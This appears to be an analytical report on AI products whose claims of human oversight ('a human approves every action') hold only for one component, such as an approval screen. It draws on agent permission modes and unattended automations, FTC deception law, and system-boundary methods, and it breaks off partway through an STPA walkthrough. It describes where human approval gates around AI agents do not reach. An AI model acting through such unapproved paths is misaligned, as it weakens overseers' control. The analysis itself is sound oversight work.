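# When oversight claims about AI products describe a component rather than the system

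## How an oversight claim can be true of one part and false of the whole

An oversight claim is a statement to buyers, users or the public that people review, approve or can stop what an AI product does. These claims tend to be short, and one worded as if it covers the whole product may describe only one component, such as the approval screen. A reader cannot tell this from the claim alone.

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that pays a company's bills, and claims on its web page that "a human approves every action". The assistant reads invoices as they arrive, matches them with orders and prepares a payment for each. The payment then waits on an approval screen until someone in the customer's finance department presses a button. The vendor's claim is accurate as a description of that screen.

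The invented product also does several things that nobody looks at before they happen. A scheduler emails suppliers at set times to remind them of missing invoices and tax forms. Each night, a sync job copies supplier records between the assistant and the customer's accounting software, and overwrites addresses and bank details where the two disagree. When a bank rejects a payment, a retry routine sends it again. A finance manager once switched on a rule that sends small refunds to customers who overpaid.

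Payment software commonly combines an approval process with actions the AI takes on its own. BILL, a bill-payment company, advertises software that flags unusual amounts during approval and, on the same page, an AI that "autonomously emails your vendors" to collect tax forms. American Banker's *How AI agents are infiltrating business payments* describes a payments agent from Intuit, the accounting-software company, that sends invoices and alerts automatically.

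### What the approval screen can and cannot catch

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps with software tools. The model only produces output. Some of that output is tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that receives and runs these calls and holds the model's permission settings. An effect is a change the system makes outside itself, such as a payment, a message or a deleted file.

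In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) define the object of study as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They use this formula to explain why a test score belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the model alone, but it also applies to oversight claims. The approval screen of the invented product is part of H, so a claim that is true of the screen may be false of S.

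An approval gate is a point where software holds an action until a person allows it. In the invented product, the model issues a tool call that names a supplier, an amount and a due date. The harness checks the call against its rules, which require a person to approve payments, so it stores the call and shows it on the screen. If the bookkeeper allows the payment, the harness passes the call to the bank. Otherwise, it drops the call and notifies the model.

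Approval gates differ in how much one approval covers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of how people and agents share security decisions, found that most of the 15 systems it compared request approval for individual commands or calls. Others request it once for a tool or once for a group of related actions.

All of these gates apply to the model's tool calls, but the invented scheduler makes none. It is a few lines of conventional code that contact the email service at a fixed hour, and the sync job and the retry routine are built the same way. An engineer who counts tool calls can therefore say truthfully that a human approves every action, but the same claim is false if a supplier makes it about emails.

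No technical standard closes this gap. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used open specification for connecting models to tools, states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call. In such specifications, "should" marks a recommendation, while requirements use "must". The same page lets application developers choose the form of user interaction, and its recommendation covers only tool calls.

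The word "approves" describes only some kinds of oversight, because people can oversee software at different moments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints "in the loop", monitoring "on the loop" and review in batches. A person who approves an action beforehand decides whether its effect occurs. A person who watches during the work can stop it if they notice a problem in time. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that five offer a "watch mode" of this kind. A person who reviews the work afterwards can only try to repair its effects, some of which are hard to repair.

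Design advice sometimes fails to distinguish between these. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "soft gate" for actions such as sending email, where the agent goes ahead and the user receives a notice and can undo the action. But a user probably cannot undo an email that the recipient has already read. By the definition used here, a soft gate is not an approval gate, because it does not hold the action.

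### Five ways the scope slips

The simplest form of this error is to treat a claim about one module as a claim about the whole product. The invented vendor's sentence is true of the payments module but false of reminders, supplier records, retries and refunds. Staufer and colleagues describe a real product with the same division, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it in background workflows. The researchers found that six of the 30 products they surveyed have agents that start on an event, such as a new email or a database change, and work without human involvement. They read public documentation and did not test the products, so these are arrangements the companies themselves disclose.

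A claim can also be true only of a product's default setting. Suppose the invented assistant arrives with approval switched on for every payment, and a customer's administrator changes the setting so that only new suppliers need a check. The web page still describes the default. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the degree of autonomy as a setting of the harness, which an operator can adjust for each task, tool or company policy. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make such a change with one keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the program asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.

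Third, an oversight claim can be true of one stage of the work and false of the whole. The bookkeeper approves a payment when it is released, but by then the model has read the amount off the invoice and picked the supplier. The sync job may also have replaced that supplier's bank details the night before. If so, she sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, approves the payment, and the money goes to an account that nobody approved.

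Stage matters for the refunds as well. The manager's rule is a standing permission, an approval given once that allows later actions without asking again. She approved the policy but has seen none of the refunds. Anthropic makes this distinction in its instructions for scheduled tasks, which are saved assignments that Claude Code runs at set times or on set events. A person writes the assignment in advance, but Anthropic specifies that the saved text "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. On that reasoning, the invented vendor could not count the manager's rule as approval of each refund.

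Suppose the invented vendor includes the approval screen only in its business plan, while the cheaper starter plan pays each bill on its due date without asking for approval. The vendor's mistake would be to advertise both plans on one web page without mentioning this difference. Ramp, which sells real accounts-payable agents, also divides features by plan, but it states in its announcement that only Plus customers get the agents' approval recommendations.

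Finally, an oversight claim can be true of one version of a product and false of a later one, as with Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the default at the time as "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (a bash command is a typed instruction to the computer). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the automated check instead of the prompts, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's programming interface had to opt in for the time being.

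Within five months, whether a person approved each command came to depend on the date, the plan and the settings. Anthropic announced all of these changes. But if a software firm had told its clients in March that a developer approves every command, that claim might have been false by September, even if the firm had changed neither the claim nor its code.

Outdated descriptions can also understate human oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation for the scheduled feature said that runs had no approval prompts. By November, it said that runs normally begin in auto mode and that some actions stop and wait for a person.

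### How the gap arises without bad faith

Nobody at the invented vendor needs to have lied. The team that built the approval screen wrote the sentence for the launch page, when the assistant only handled payments. Later, another team added reminders because customers complained about missing tax forms. The integrations team wrote the sync job, reliability engineers added retries, and the support team asked for the refund rule. Each change was small and useful. None of these teams owned the web page or would have thought of a retry as an "action" that somebody had promised to approve.

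Good engineering practice also limits which actions a person reviews. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the approval gate as three checks in sequence. Deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person reviews only what remains. The reason is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that if users always approve a certain type of action, the designer should consider making it automatic. The Singapore Consensus holds that as agents carry out longer chains of action, it becomes impossible for humans to approve each one.

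Under this advice, a well-designed product does not require a human to approve every action. The invented vendor's claim about "every" action was therefore likely to become false as the product matured, even if its engineers were careful. The advice may be sound, but a vendor that follows it needs to update the claim whenever the approval gates change.

Some builders state their exceptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computations. At the level its designers named "approve", the agent may edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. Reading needs no approval either. The agent must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a silent change there could alter its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any computation. Users can predict from these rules which actions will need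 their approval, which they could not do from the claim "a human approves every action".

The way companies divide the work can also leave each of them ignorant of part of the system. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent assembled on a platform such as Breeze is made jointly by the platform's owner and the business that configures it, and that neither fully sees what the other contributed. The owner does not know every automatic trigger its customers have set up, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Either company could therefore make an oversight claim in good faith about the part it knows.

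### Who relies on the sentence

A buyer who believes that a human approves every action may drop a second check on changes to supplier records because it seems like a waste of money. The consumer organisation Which? reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority suggests businesses have a human actively checking that an AI agent makes correct decisions. A company that bought the invented assistant partly to follow this suggestion would have a human check only on payments.

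Users, by contrast, risk having to answer for things they never saw. According to Anthropic's instructions for scheduled tasks, anything a task does through a person's connected accounts, including code changes and chat messages, appears as that person. If the invented assistant sends its reminders from the bookkeeper's address, an annoyed supplier will write back to her.

The supplier never chose the product. Zhu and Cai keep affected people separate from U in their formula because they can bear the consequences without delegating anything or operating the system. They therefore need their own means of notice, complaint and remedy. The supplier in the invented case may not know that software changed its bank details. If it has read the vendor's web page, it may well assume that a person changed them.

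The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that both the organisations that deploy automated decision systems and the people affected may believe that human operators will inevitably detect and deal with anything that goes wrong. The paper concerns systems that do have human oversight, and the belief is even less safe where that oversight covers only one module.

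### True, effective, safe

Whether an oversight claim is true, whether the oversight works and whether the product is safe are separate questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

Suppose the invented vendor rebuilt its product so that the bookkeeper had to approve every reminder, record change, retry and refund on the approval screen. The sentence would now be true. But the queue would be much longer, and the bookkeeper might start pressing the button each time without reading. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They argue that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that overseers need. The EDPS likewise reserves the word "effective" for human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A later checklist (EDPS, 2026)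 adds that this depends significantly on how an organisation designs and implements the oversight. Only tests of the bookkeeper's approvals can show whether they meet that standard.

A product can be fairly safe even if the claim about its oversight is false. If the reminders use a fixed text and refunds are capped at a low amount, neither may do much harm. Removing the person might even reduce the danger. Anthropic reports that its automated check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in the company's own tests. If a similar check did as well with bills, the invented vendor could replace the bookkeeper with it and have a safer product, even though its web page would then be wrong about every payment.

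Effective oversight does not by itself make a product safe. A bookkeeper might catch every mistaken payment while a thief copies bank details from a poorly protected database. If a vendor responds to a complaint about the word "every" in its oversight claim by citing its limit on refunds, it addresses safety but does not answer the complaint.

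## Reading the claim: what a buyer is entitled to take from it

A vendor and a buyer can in good faith understand "a human approves every action" differently. The vendor's staff may mean only payments, while the buyer takes it to cover everything the software does. Advertising law has a settled method for deciding which reading counts. In the United States, that method comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The ban has no exception for software, and the FTC has already used it against companies that sell AI products.

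### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws deceptive acts and practices without defining them. The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to a congressional committee, drew a definition from the agency's past cases. A seller deceives if it represents or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy statement.

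The FTC does not have to find a buyer who was misled, because a claim only has to be likely to mislead. The FTC also does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead. The invented vendor wrote its sentence when the assistant only handled payments, and nobody there has lied since, but this would not help it much. Intent mostly counts against sellers, because the FTC presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it.

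A claim can be express or implied. An express claim states its meaning outright. To identify an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole document, how its phrases are placed together, and the kind of product on sale. In one of its examples, a Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the label implied that a mouthwash which kills germs can also prevent or cure colds. The invented vendor could make the same mistake. "A human approves every action" is an express claim about who does what. If the vendor prints it under a heading about payment fraud, the page also implies that the approvals stop fraud, which is a claim about how well they work.

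Omissions follow a narrower rule. The FTC accepts that a seller may leave out facts that buyers would have found useful. An omission becomes deceptive when the seller's other statements create a false belief that the missing fact would have corrected. A vendor that doesn't mention human oversight has no duty under this rule to describe its scheduler. If it claims oversight of "every action" but leaves out the scheduler, the claim is a half-truth.

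The FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable reader would understand it, which protects sellers from absurd complaints. It quotes an earlier decision on "Danish pastry", under which a baker does not deceive anyone by using the name, even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. The standard also protects buyers, because a reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive when it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule decides many arguments over oversight claims. The invented vendor would have to show that the buyer's broad reading is unreasonable, not just that its own narrow reading is reasonable.

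Materiality is usually the easiest element to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies do not pay to advertise things buyers ignore. It also treats information about safety or a product's central characteristics as material in most cases, though a seller may rebut the presumption with evidence. A claim can be material without changing the decision to buy. The FTC's example is its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which owners would read after they had the car. Similarly, a finance manager who stops checking changes to supplier records because of the vendor's sentence has changed her conduct, even if she would have bought the assistant anyway.

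### The sentence word by word

"A human" could mean almost anyone, including the customer's bookkeeper, an employee of the vendor, or a contractor who clears a queue for dozens of companies at once, but it cannot mean a second AI model. A buyer in a finance department will probably picture a colleague, or at least somebody who knows the business and has the authority to refuse.

"Approves" is in the present tense and has no condition attached, so it means that people do approve actions. That commits the vendor to more than "can approve" or "stays in control" would. In the narrowest sense, approving means pressing a button before the action goes ahead. A fuller reading also requires that the person sees enough to judge the action, does judge it, and could say no. A soft gate, which lets the action go ahead and notifies the user, fits neither reading.

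Standing permissions are a harder case. Few people would call it misleading to say that a tenant who sets up a monthly rent payment has approved every instalment. But the tenant knows who will receive the money and how much, whereas the manager who switched on the refund rule in the invented product knows only an upper limit, and the software picks the customers and the sums. The more of an action's details a person fixes in advance, the more reasonable it is to call the permission an approval of that action.

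"Every" is the hardest word for the vendor to qualify, since one exception makes the sentence false. Context can narrow it, as when a host says everyone has eaten and means the guests. A vendor could likewise argue that "every action" on a page about payments means every payment. That argument has some force if the sentence appears under the heading "Payments" beside a picture of the approval screen, but at the top of the product's home page, nothing nearby narrows the meaning. The vendor might also say it meant every action the settings send for approval, but that would make the claim empty, because a product that sent one payment a year for approval would satisfy it.

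The meaning of "action" varies most with the reader's job. An engineer may think of tool calls, an accountant of payments, and a supplier of the email it received or the bank details that somebody changed. If the bank rejected a payment and the software sent it again to the same account for the same amount, the bookkeeper would probably say that she had approved it, unless the first attempt had in fact gone through and the supplier was paid twice. Opening an invoice is literally an action, but a buyer who complained that nobody had approved it would be reading the word too literally. It is sensible to define an action by its effects. Buyers care about approval because an action may change something outside the software that they cannot easily change back.

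The same sentence can mean that a person presses a button before each payment leaves the payments module, or that somebody at the customer's company judges each payment, message and record change before it happens. The invented product fits only the narrow meaning, but a buyer could reasonably understand the broad one. Under the FTC's rule on double meanings, the vendor must either make the broad meaning true or choose words that rule it out.

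### Net impression and the small print

The FTC judges advertising, including a vendor's web page, by its net impression, which is what a reasonable reader takes from the whole. It borrows a court's phrase for this, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". This principle can help a vendor whose page states plainly, next to the claim, that reminders and record updates run automatically, but it works against one that describes its approval screen accurately under the heading "Nothing happens without you".

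Sellers often try to qualify a broad headline with a footnote. According to the FTC, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. In a case against the grocer Giant Food, the FTC agreed with a finding that very few readers, if any, would bother to read the fine-print disclaimer.

The FTC allows advertisers to qualify some claims in footnotes, as its Litton Industries case shows. Litton advertised the results of a survey of service technicians, and a footnote disclosed that the survey covered only Litton-authorised agencies. The FTC found that footnote inadequate because the headline had given a misleading impression of who took part. It accepted another footnote, which read "Litton and one other brand", as a fair way to disclose "a qualification of only limited relevance". Whether a footnote is adequate therefore depends on how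 much it narrows the headline claim. A footnote saying that approval applies only to payments would exclude most of what "every action" covers.

A qualification can correct a misleading claim if readers cannot avoid seeing it. The FTC once cleared a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. An AI vendor might do something similar by showing each customer a list of the automatic functions before the customer signs. A later correction is weaker. If a seller uses a deceptive claim to secure the first contact with a buyer, the seller may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A money-back guarantee does not excuse the claim either.

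A dispute over cheese shows how a footnote can fail. In the early 1980s Kraft was losing sales of its Singles, individually wrapped cheese slices, to cheaper imitations. It ran advertisements telling parents that "Kraft has five ounces per slice", meaning five ounces of milk, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow". The television version showed milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. Kraft did use five ounces of milk for each slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC charged the company with implying that a slice held as much calcium as the milk.

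Kraft changed "has" to "is made from" in January 1986 and added a footnote giving the true figure of 70% in March 1987. The administrative judge found these changes confusing, inconspicuous and too weak to dispel the impression. The FTC upheld the decision with some modifications, and Kraft took it to a federal appeals court.

In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), Kraft argued that an accurate advertisement could not deceive anyone. Judge Flaum, writing for the court, replied that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications", because the average consumer is unlikely to know that processing removes calcium. The invented vendor's sentence has the same structure. The vendor correctly reports an input, a click on each payment, and leaves the buyer to infer an outcome, that no money moves without a person's agreement. The buyer is unlikely to know that a sync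 job may have replaced the supplier's bank details the night before.

Kraft objected mainly that the FTC commissioners had watched the advertisements and decided for themselves what they implied, without relying on a consumer survey. It argued that advertisers could not predict such judgments and would retreat into vague, feel-good advertising that tells buyers less. Flaum thought this was a serious argument about policy but not about law. He held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis when an implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement", but may not look for meanings that a reader could barely imagine.

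The ruling has limits as a precedent. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, which is a lenient standard, and did not interpret the advertisements afresh. In lawsuits between competitors under a different statute, the Lanham Act, courts generally ask for outside evidence of what an implied claim conveys. The Supreme Court declined to hear Kraft's case in 1993, but the argument over such evidence continued. Stolle (1995), in *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising*, proposed that the FTC address the matter through interpretive rules. This dispute matters more for a slogan such as "you stay in charge" than for "a human approves every action", where the word "every" expressly makes the claim broad.

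Kraft also denied that the calcium gap was material, and cited a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they knew about it. The FTC relied instead on Kraft's own surveys, in which 71% of respondents rated calcium as extremely or very important to their purchase. It also noted that Kraft had kept running the advertisements after warnings from ABC, its advertising agency and a consumer group. Flaum found the FTC's inference reasonable. A vendor could probably show that few customers would cancel over an unapproved reminder email. After *Kraft*, the FTC could answer with evidence that buyers care about human approval in general, or that the sales team kept the sentence after engineers had objected to it.

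### When a claim is true of one part

Regulators of environmental advertising have written the most explicit rules on whether a claim covers a whole product or only part of it. In its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, the FTC tells marketers how it expects reasonable people to read words such as "recyclable". Under Section 260.3(b), a marketer should specify whether a claim refers to the product, the packaging, a service, or just a portion of one of these, unless the context makes it clear.

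The FTC illustrates the rule with a new shower curtain in a plastic package labelled "recyclable". Because a shopper cannot tell whether the claim is about the package or the curtain, the FTC considers the label deceptive if any part of either cannot be recycled, apart from "minor, incidental components". A soft drink bottle's cap is such a component, so the FTC does not consider it deceptive to label the bottle "recycled" when everything but the cap is made from recycled material.

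The exception does not cover a small component that significantly reduces the ability to recycle the product. An unqualified "recyclable" claim for that product is deceptive. Whether a part is minor therefore depends on its effect on the property the seller is advertising, not on its size alone.

The invented vendor's web page is ambiguous in the same way as the shower curtain example. A buyer cannot tell whether "every action" refers to the payments module or to the whole assistant, and by the FTC's reasoning the sentence would have to be true of both. The Green Guides also cover statements that are accurate but inflated, such as a rug label claiming "50% more recycled content than before" when the maker had raised the content from 2% to 3%. A vendor could similarly advertise 50% more human review after going from reviewing two actions in a hundred to reviewing three.

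The European Union has gone further and banned such claims outright. Recital 11 of *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) describes the banned practice as making an environmental claim about the entire product "when it actually concerns only a certain aspect of the product". Its example is a product marketed as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is. The ban also covers claims about a trader's whole business that are true only of one unrepresentative activity, such as a company's suggestion that it runs on renewable energy when several of its sites burn fossil fuels. The recital does not include the FTC's exception for minor components.

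The directive applies from 27 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), the ban belongs to a list of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that the claim affected anyone's decision to buy. The American test, by contrast, requires the claim to be material. Penalties depend on the member state. Ireland's Department of Enterprise mentions possible fines of up to 4% of turnover or €2 million.

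Neither set of rules covers software oversight, but the FTC has pursued a software company over a claim with the same fault. In November 2020 it published a complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc*, together with a proposed settlement. Zoom had promised "End-to-end encryption for all meetings" on its website. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants hold the keys that unlock a conversation, so even the company that carries it cannot listen in. The FTC alleged that this was true only of meetings held through Connecter, a product that ran on a customer's own servers, and that for other meetings Zoom's servers kept keys that would have let the company see and hear the conversation.

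Zoom users who moved the cursor over a green padlock during a meeting saw a message that the connection was end-to-end encrypted. The company made similar statements in its security guides, a white paper, blog posts and replies to customers who asked. The FTC counted all of these as representations, which suggests that a "human approved" badge inside an AI product would count as well.

The complaint describes a claim that was true of one stage of the work and false of another. Zoom told customers that it stored recordings encrypted once a meeting had ended. The FTC alleged that recordings stayed unencrypted on Zoom's servers for up to 60 days before moving to encrypted storage. Each recording did eventually reach encrypted storage, just as each payment in the invented product does reach the bookkeeper.

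In April 2020, Zoom's chief product officer acknowledged that the company had used "end-to-end encryption" differently from its commonly accepted definition, but wrote that Zoom had never intended to deceive its customers. The FTC still brought a case against Zoom. A vendor is in a similar position if it privately defines "action" as a tool call, or "approves" as a rule that somebody once switched on, while its customers use the words in the ordinary way.

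Zoom settled, so no court tested these allegations. Two commissioners dissented, but the objections reported by JD Supra, a legal commentary site, were to the settlement's terms, which gave users no redress, imposed no monetary penalty and did not address privacy. The case against Zoom was also easier to make than one against the invented vendor would be. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC said the promised encryption was missing from "most" meetings, whereas the assistant's claim is true of payments, the product's main purpose.

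### How far the comparison goes

The reasoning behind the shower-curtain example carries over to AI because it applies the general test that a claim must be true of the whole product if reasonable buyers may take it to cover the whole product. The green rules and their examples have no authority outside environmental marketing. Even for green claims, they are not binding in the United States, where the FTC must still prove deception under Section 5 in every case it brings.

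The European ban is further removed from AI oversight claims. It covers environmental claims made to consumers, so it would not cover an oversight claim about an assistant sold to companies, because the claim is not environmental and the buyers are not consumers, although member states may extend consumer protection to businesses. The general European law on unfair commercial practices does apply to AI products sold to consumers. According to the European Commission, it covers factually correct statements whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. Under this law, unlike under the ban, the authority must show a likely effect on the consumer's decision.

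In preparing the revision, the FTC also commissioned a survey about how people read green claims, which 3,777 people completed. According to the FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010), the results suggested that consumers understand claims about renewable materials and renewable energy differently from the marketers who make them. The survey doesn't show what a finance manager understands by "approves". A vendor in doubt could show its page to a sample of likely buyers and ask which of the product's functions they expect to wait for a person's approval.

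The case for stating a claim's scope is stronger for software than for packaging. A shopper who reads "recyclable" on a packaged shower curtain can see that the curtain and its wrapper are separate things, and so may notice the ambiguity and turn the package over for details. A software buyer cannot see a sync job, and one who has never heard of the retry routine has no reason to wonder whether the claim includes it.

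A careless comparison does the most harm when it relies on the exception for minor components. Suppose the invented vendor moves its reminders, retries and refunds behind the approval screen. The sync job is then the only unattended path, meaning a route by which the system produces an effect without passing an approval gate. In one month, people at a customer company approve 1,990 effects, and the sync job changes the bank details of 10 suppliers. Coverage, the share of all effects that passed an approval gate, is 1,990 out of 2,000, or 99.5%. The vendor might well call the remaining 0.5% minor, even though it consists entirely of changes to suppliers' bank details.

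But those ten changes decide where later payments go. If one is wrong, or a thief planted it, the bookkeeper may approve a dozen payments to the wrong account, and each will count towards the 99.5%. The FTC's exception for minor parts doesn't cover a small part that significantly undermines the advertised property. The vendor advertises human control over what the assistant does, and the sync job undermines that control over the largest sums involved. If the 0.5% were instead ten automatic thank-you notes with fixed wording, the vendor could reasonably treat them as minor, like a bottle cap.

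### Puffery and the well-informed buyer

A vendor whose claim is challenged might say that nobody takes such slogans literally. The FTC does allow puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and it generally does not pursue subjective claims about taste, feel or appearance. It has described puffery as statements for which neither the agency nor the consumer "would expect documentation".

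On that description, "a human approves every action" is unlikely to count as puffery. It specifies an actor, an activity and a quantity, and a buyer could check it against a log. "Oversight you can feel good about" is much closer to puffery, and "humans at the heart of everything we do" probably qualifies. But vague wording gives a seller only limited protection. The seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, and the FTC disagreed because the phrase lent weight to grossly exaggerated claims around it. A vendor's vague slogan can likewise lend weight to firm statements about approvals on the same page.

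The more serious defence is that the customers are businesses whose staff read the documentation before they buy. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It gives the example of a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors, which it would read in light of what doctors know. It also considers whether an omitted fact is available from other sources. If a vendor sells only to large companies whose security teams study its technical manual and question its engineers, and the manual lists the scheduler and the sync job, a reasonable buyer in that group may take "every action" to mean every payment.

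Few vendors can count on sophisticated customers. Of the roughly 600,000 paying customers Zoom had in July 2019, about 88% were small businesses with ten or fewer employees, according to the FTC, and companies of that size are also natural customers for software that pays bills. The FTC's Green Guides expressly apply to sales between businesses, so the agency does not assume that a commercial buyer can look after itself. It is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap, frequent purchases that buyers can easily judge, since a seller who misleads them loses their repeat business. An accounts-payable system is neither cheap nor frequently bought, and it is hard to judge. A company may use one for a year before discovering, from an altered bank account, what the sync job does.

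The defence also depends on the documentation being right. When Zoom's customers asked about encryption, the company repeated the claim and referred them to a security guide that also made it, so buyers who checked were no better informed than those who didn't. The invented vendor would have the same problem if its manual described the approval screen in detail but left out the retry routine, or if a salesperson answered a question about refunds by quoting the web page.

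## Drawing the boundary: which automation counts as part of the product

A vendor and a buyer who agree on what "approves" and "action" mean may still disagree about whose actions count. The invented vendor could argue that the sync job belongs to the customer's accounting software, or that the program that installs updates is part of running a software company, not part of the assistant. Both arguments are about the system boundary, which determines which parts and activities a claim covers. No settled rule exists for drawing this boundary for an oversight claim, but security assessors, safety engineers, auditors and judges have drawn similar ones for their own purposes, and some of their reasoning applies here.

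### Four possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary is the module, which in the invented product is the approval screen and the payments held for approval. One team builds and controls all of it, so the claim is easy to check, and a test result stays valid until someone changes the module's code. A vendor can fairly use this boundary if it names the module in the claim. Otherwise, buyers will apply the claim to the assistant they are paying for.

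The product as sold includes everything the vendor supplies under the product's name, in its standard settings, so the scheduler, the sync job and the retry routine all count. The vendor knows these parts and advertises them together on its web page. This boundary also fits the Green Guides' rule that an unqualified claim should hold for the whole product. Its weakness is that customers change the settings.

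The product as deployed includes whatever one customer has connected, switched on or switched off, such as the finance manager's refund rule. The argument for this boundary is that only deployed products affect anyone. For example, a supplier whose bank details have changed is affected by how one company has set up the product, not by the version the vendor advertises.

Two deployments of the same software can differ greatly. Cline is an AI coding agent that programmers run in their editor or from a command line. According to Cline's documentation page *Auto Approve*, users can let the agent read files, edit files or run commands without asking. If a user exempts only "safe" commands, Cline has no fixed list to apply, so the AI model marks which commands still need approval. A setting called YOLO mode approves everything, and no confirmation box appears when the user turns it on. The main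 argument against using this boundary for a public claim is that a vendor can't guarantee how each customer has configured these settings.

The widest possible boundary includes the vendor's whole operation, along with the automation it uses to build, update and support the product. The invented vendor might have a support bot that can change a customer's settings, and an update program that can replace the approval screen overnight. Whoever controls the updates ultimately controls the approval screen, so leaving updates out seems odd. But the vendor's operation also includes its payroll software, and readers wouldn't take a claim about bill payments to cover that.

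Coverage depends heavily on the choice of boundary. Suppose that in one month a customer's bookkeeper approves 400 payments, while the assistant, unattended, sends 600 reminders, changes 90 supplier records and retries 10 payments. Coverage is 100% for the module (400 of 400) but about 36% for the product as sold (400 of 1,100). If this customer's refund rule also sends 100 refunds, coverage of the deployed product is about 33% (400 of 1,200). Five automatic updates from the vendor would lower that by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though one of them could remove the approval gate altogether. A vendor can therefore report much higher coverage by choosing the module, though this difference doesn't establish which boundary is right.

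### How security assessors, safety engineers and auditors choose

US federal agencies follow a procedure from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before they put a computer system into use. A senior official has to formally accept the system's risks, and therefore has to know what the system includes. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) calls the limits of the system its authorization boundary, which marks what the organisation agrees to protect and can enclose people and procedures as well as software.

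The agency first works out which functions the system supports, who has an interest in it and which assets need protection. The official then studies design documents, network diagrams and organisation charts, consults the system's owner, and decides which elements fall inside the boundary. Elements usually belong together if the same managers control their budget or operation. Serving the same function, handling similar information or running in similar surroundings are also reasons to group them. Once the official has documented the boundary, the agency traces how information moves through the system, chooses protections and tests them. The official accepts or rejects the remaining risk. Staff then monitor the system and revisit the boundary from time to time.

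Some things a system depends on stay outside its boundary, such as a login service that many systems share. NIST calls these enabling systems. The agency must still consider the risks that come in through the connection. NIST also lets an agency divide a complex system into subsystems, each with its own boundary, but the whole system keeps the security rating of its most sensitive part. By that logic, the invented vendor could treat the sync job as a separate subsystem, but doing so wouldn't lower the assistant's security rating.

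NIST gives organisations considerable freedom in drawing the boundary, because including too much makes risk management needlessly complex and including too little leaves more systems to manage separately. The boundary's purpose is to settle who is responsible for what. An agency might reasonably put the reminder scheduler under one manager and the payments under another, but a vendor that did the same could not expect its buyers to know about the division or to read the web page with that in mind.

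Safety engineers start from the harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding out how accidents could happen before they do. Its premise is that safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how parts interact and can't be established by checking each part alone. The handbook gives the example of a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the programmers had left this movement out of the simulator. Pilots waiting to feel it pressed harder and longer than they needed to, so the pedals broke even though they were sound and the pilots were competent.

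STPA has four steps, and the invented product can illustrate all of them:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system's boundary. The loss here might be money that goes to a thief, and the hazard a supplier record with bank details that nobody has confirmed.
2. They draw a control structure, which shows who or what directs each process and what information comes back. The bookkeeper releases payments, and the screen shows her a name and an amount. The sync job rewrites the record that supplies the account number.
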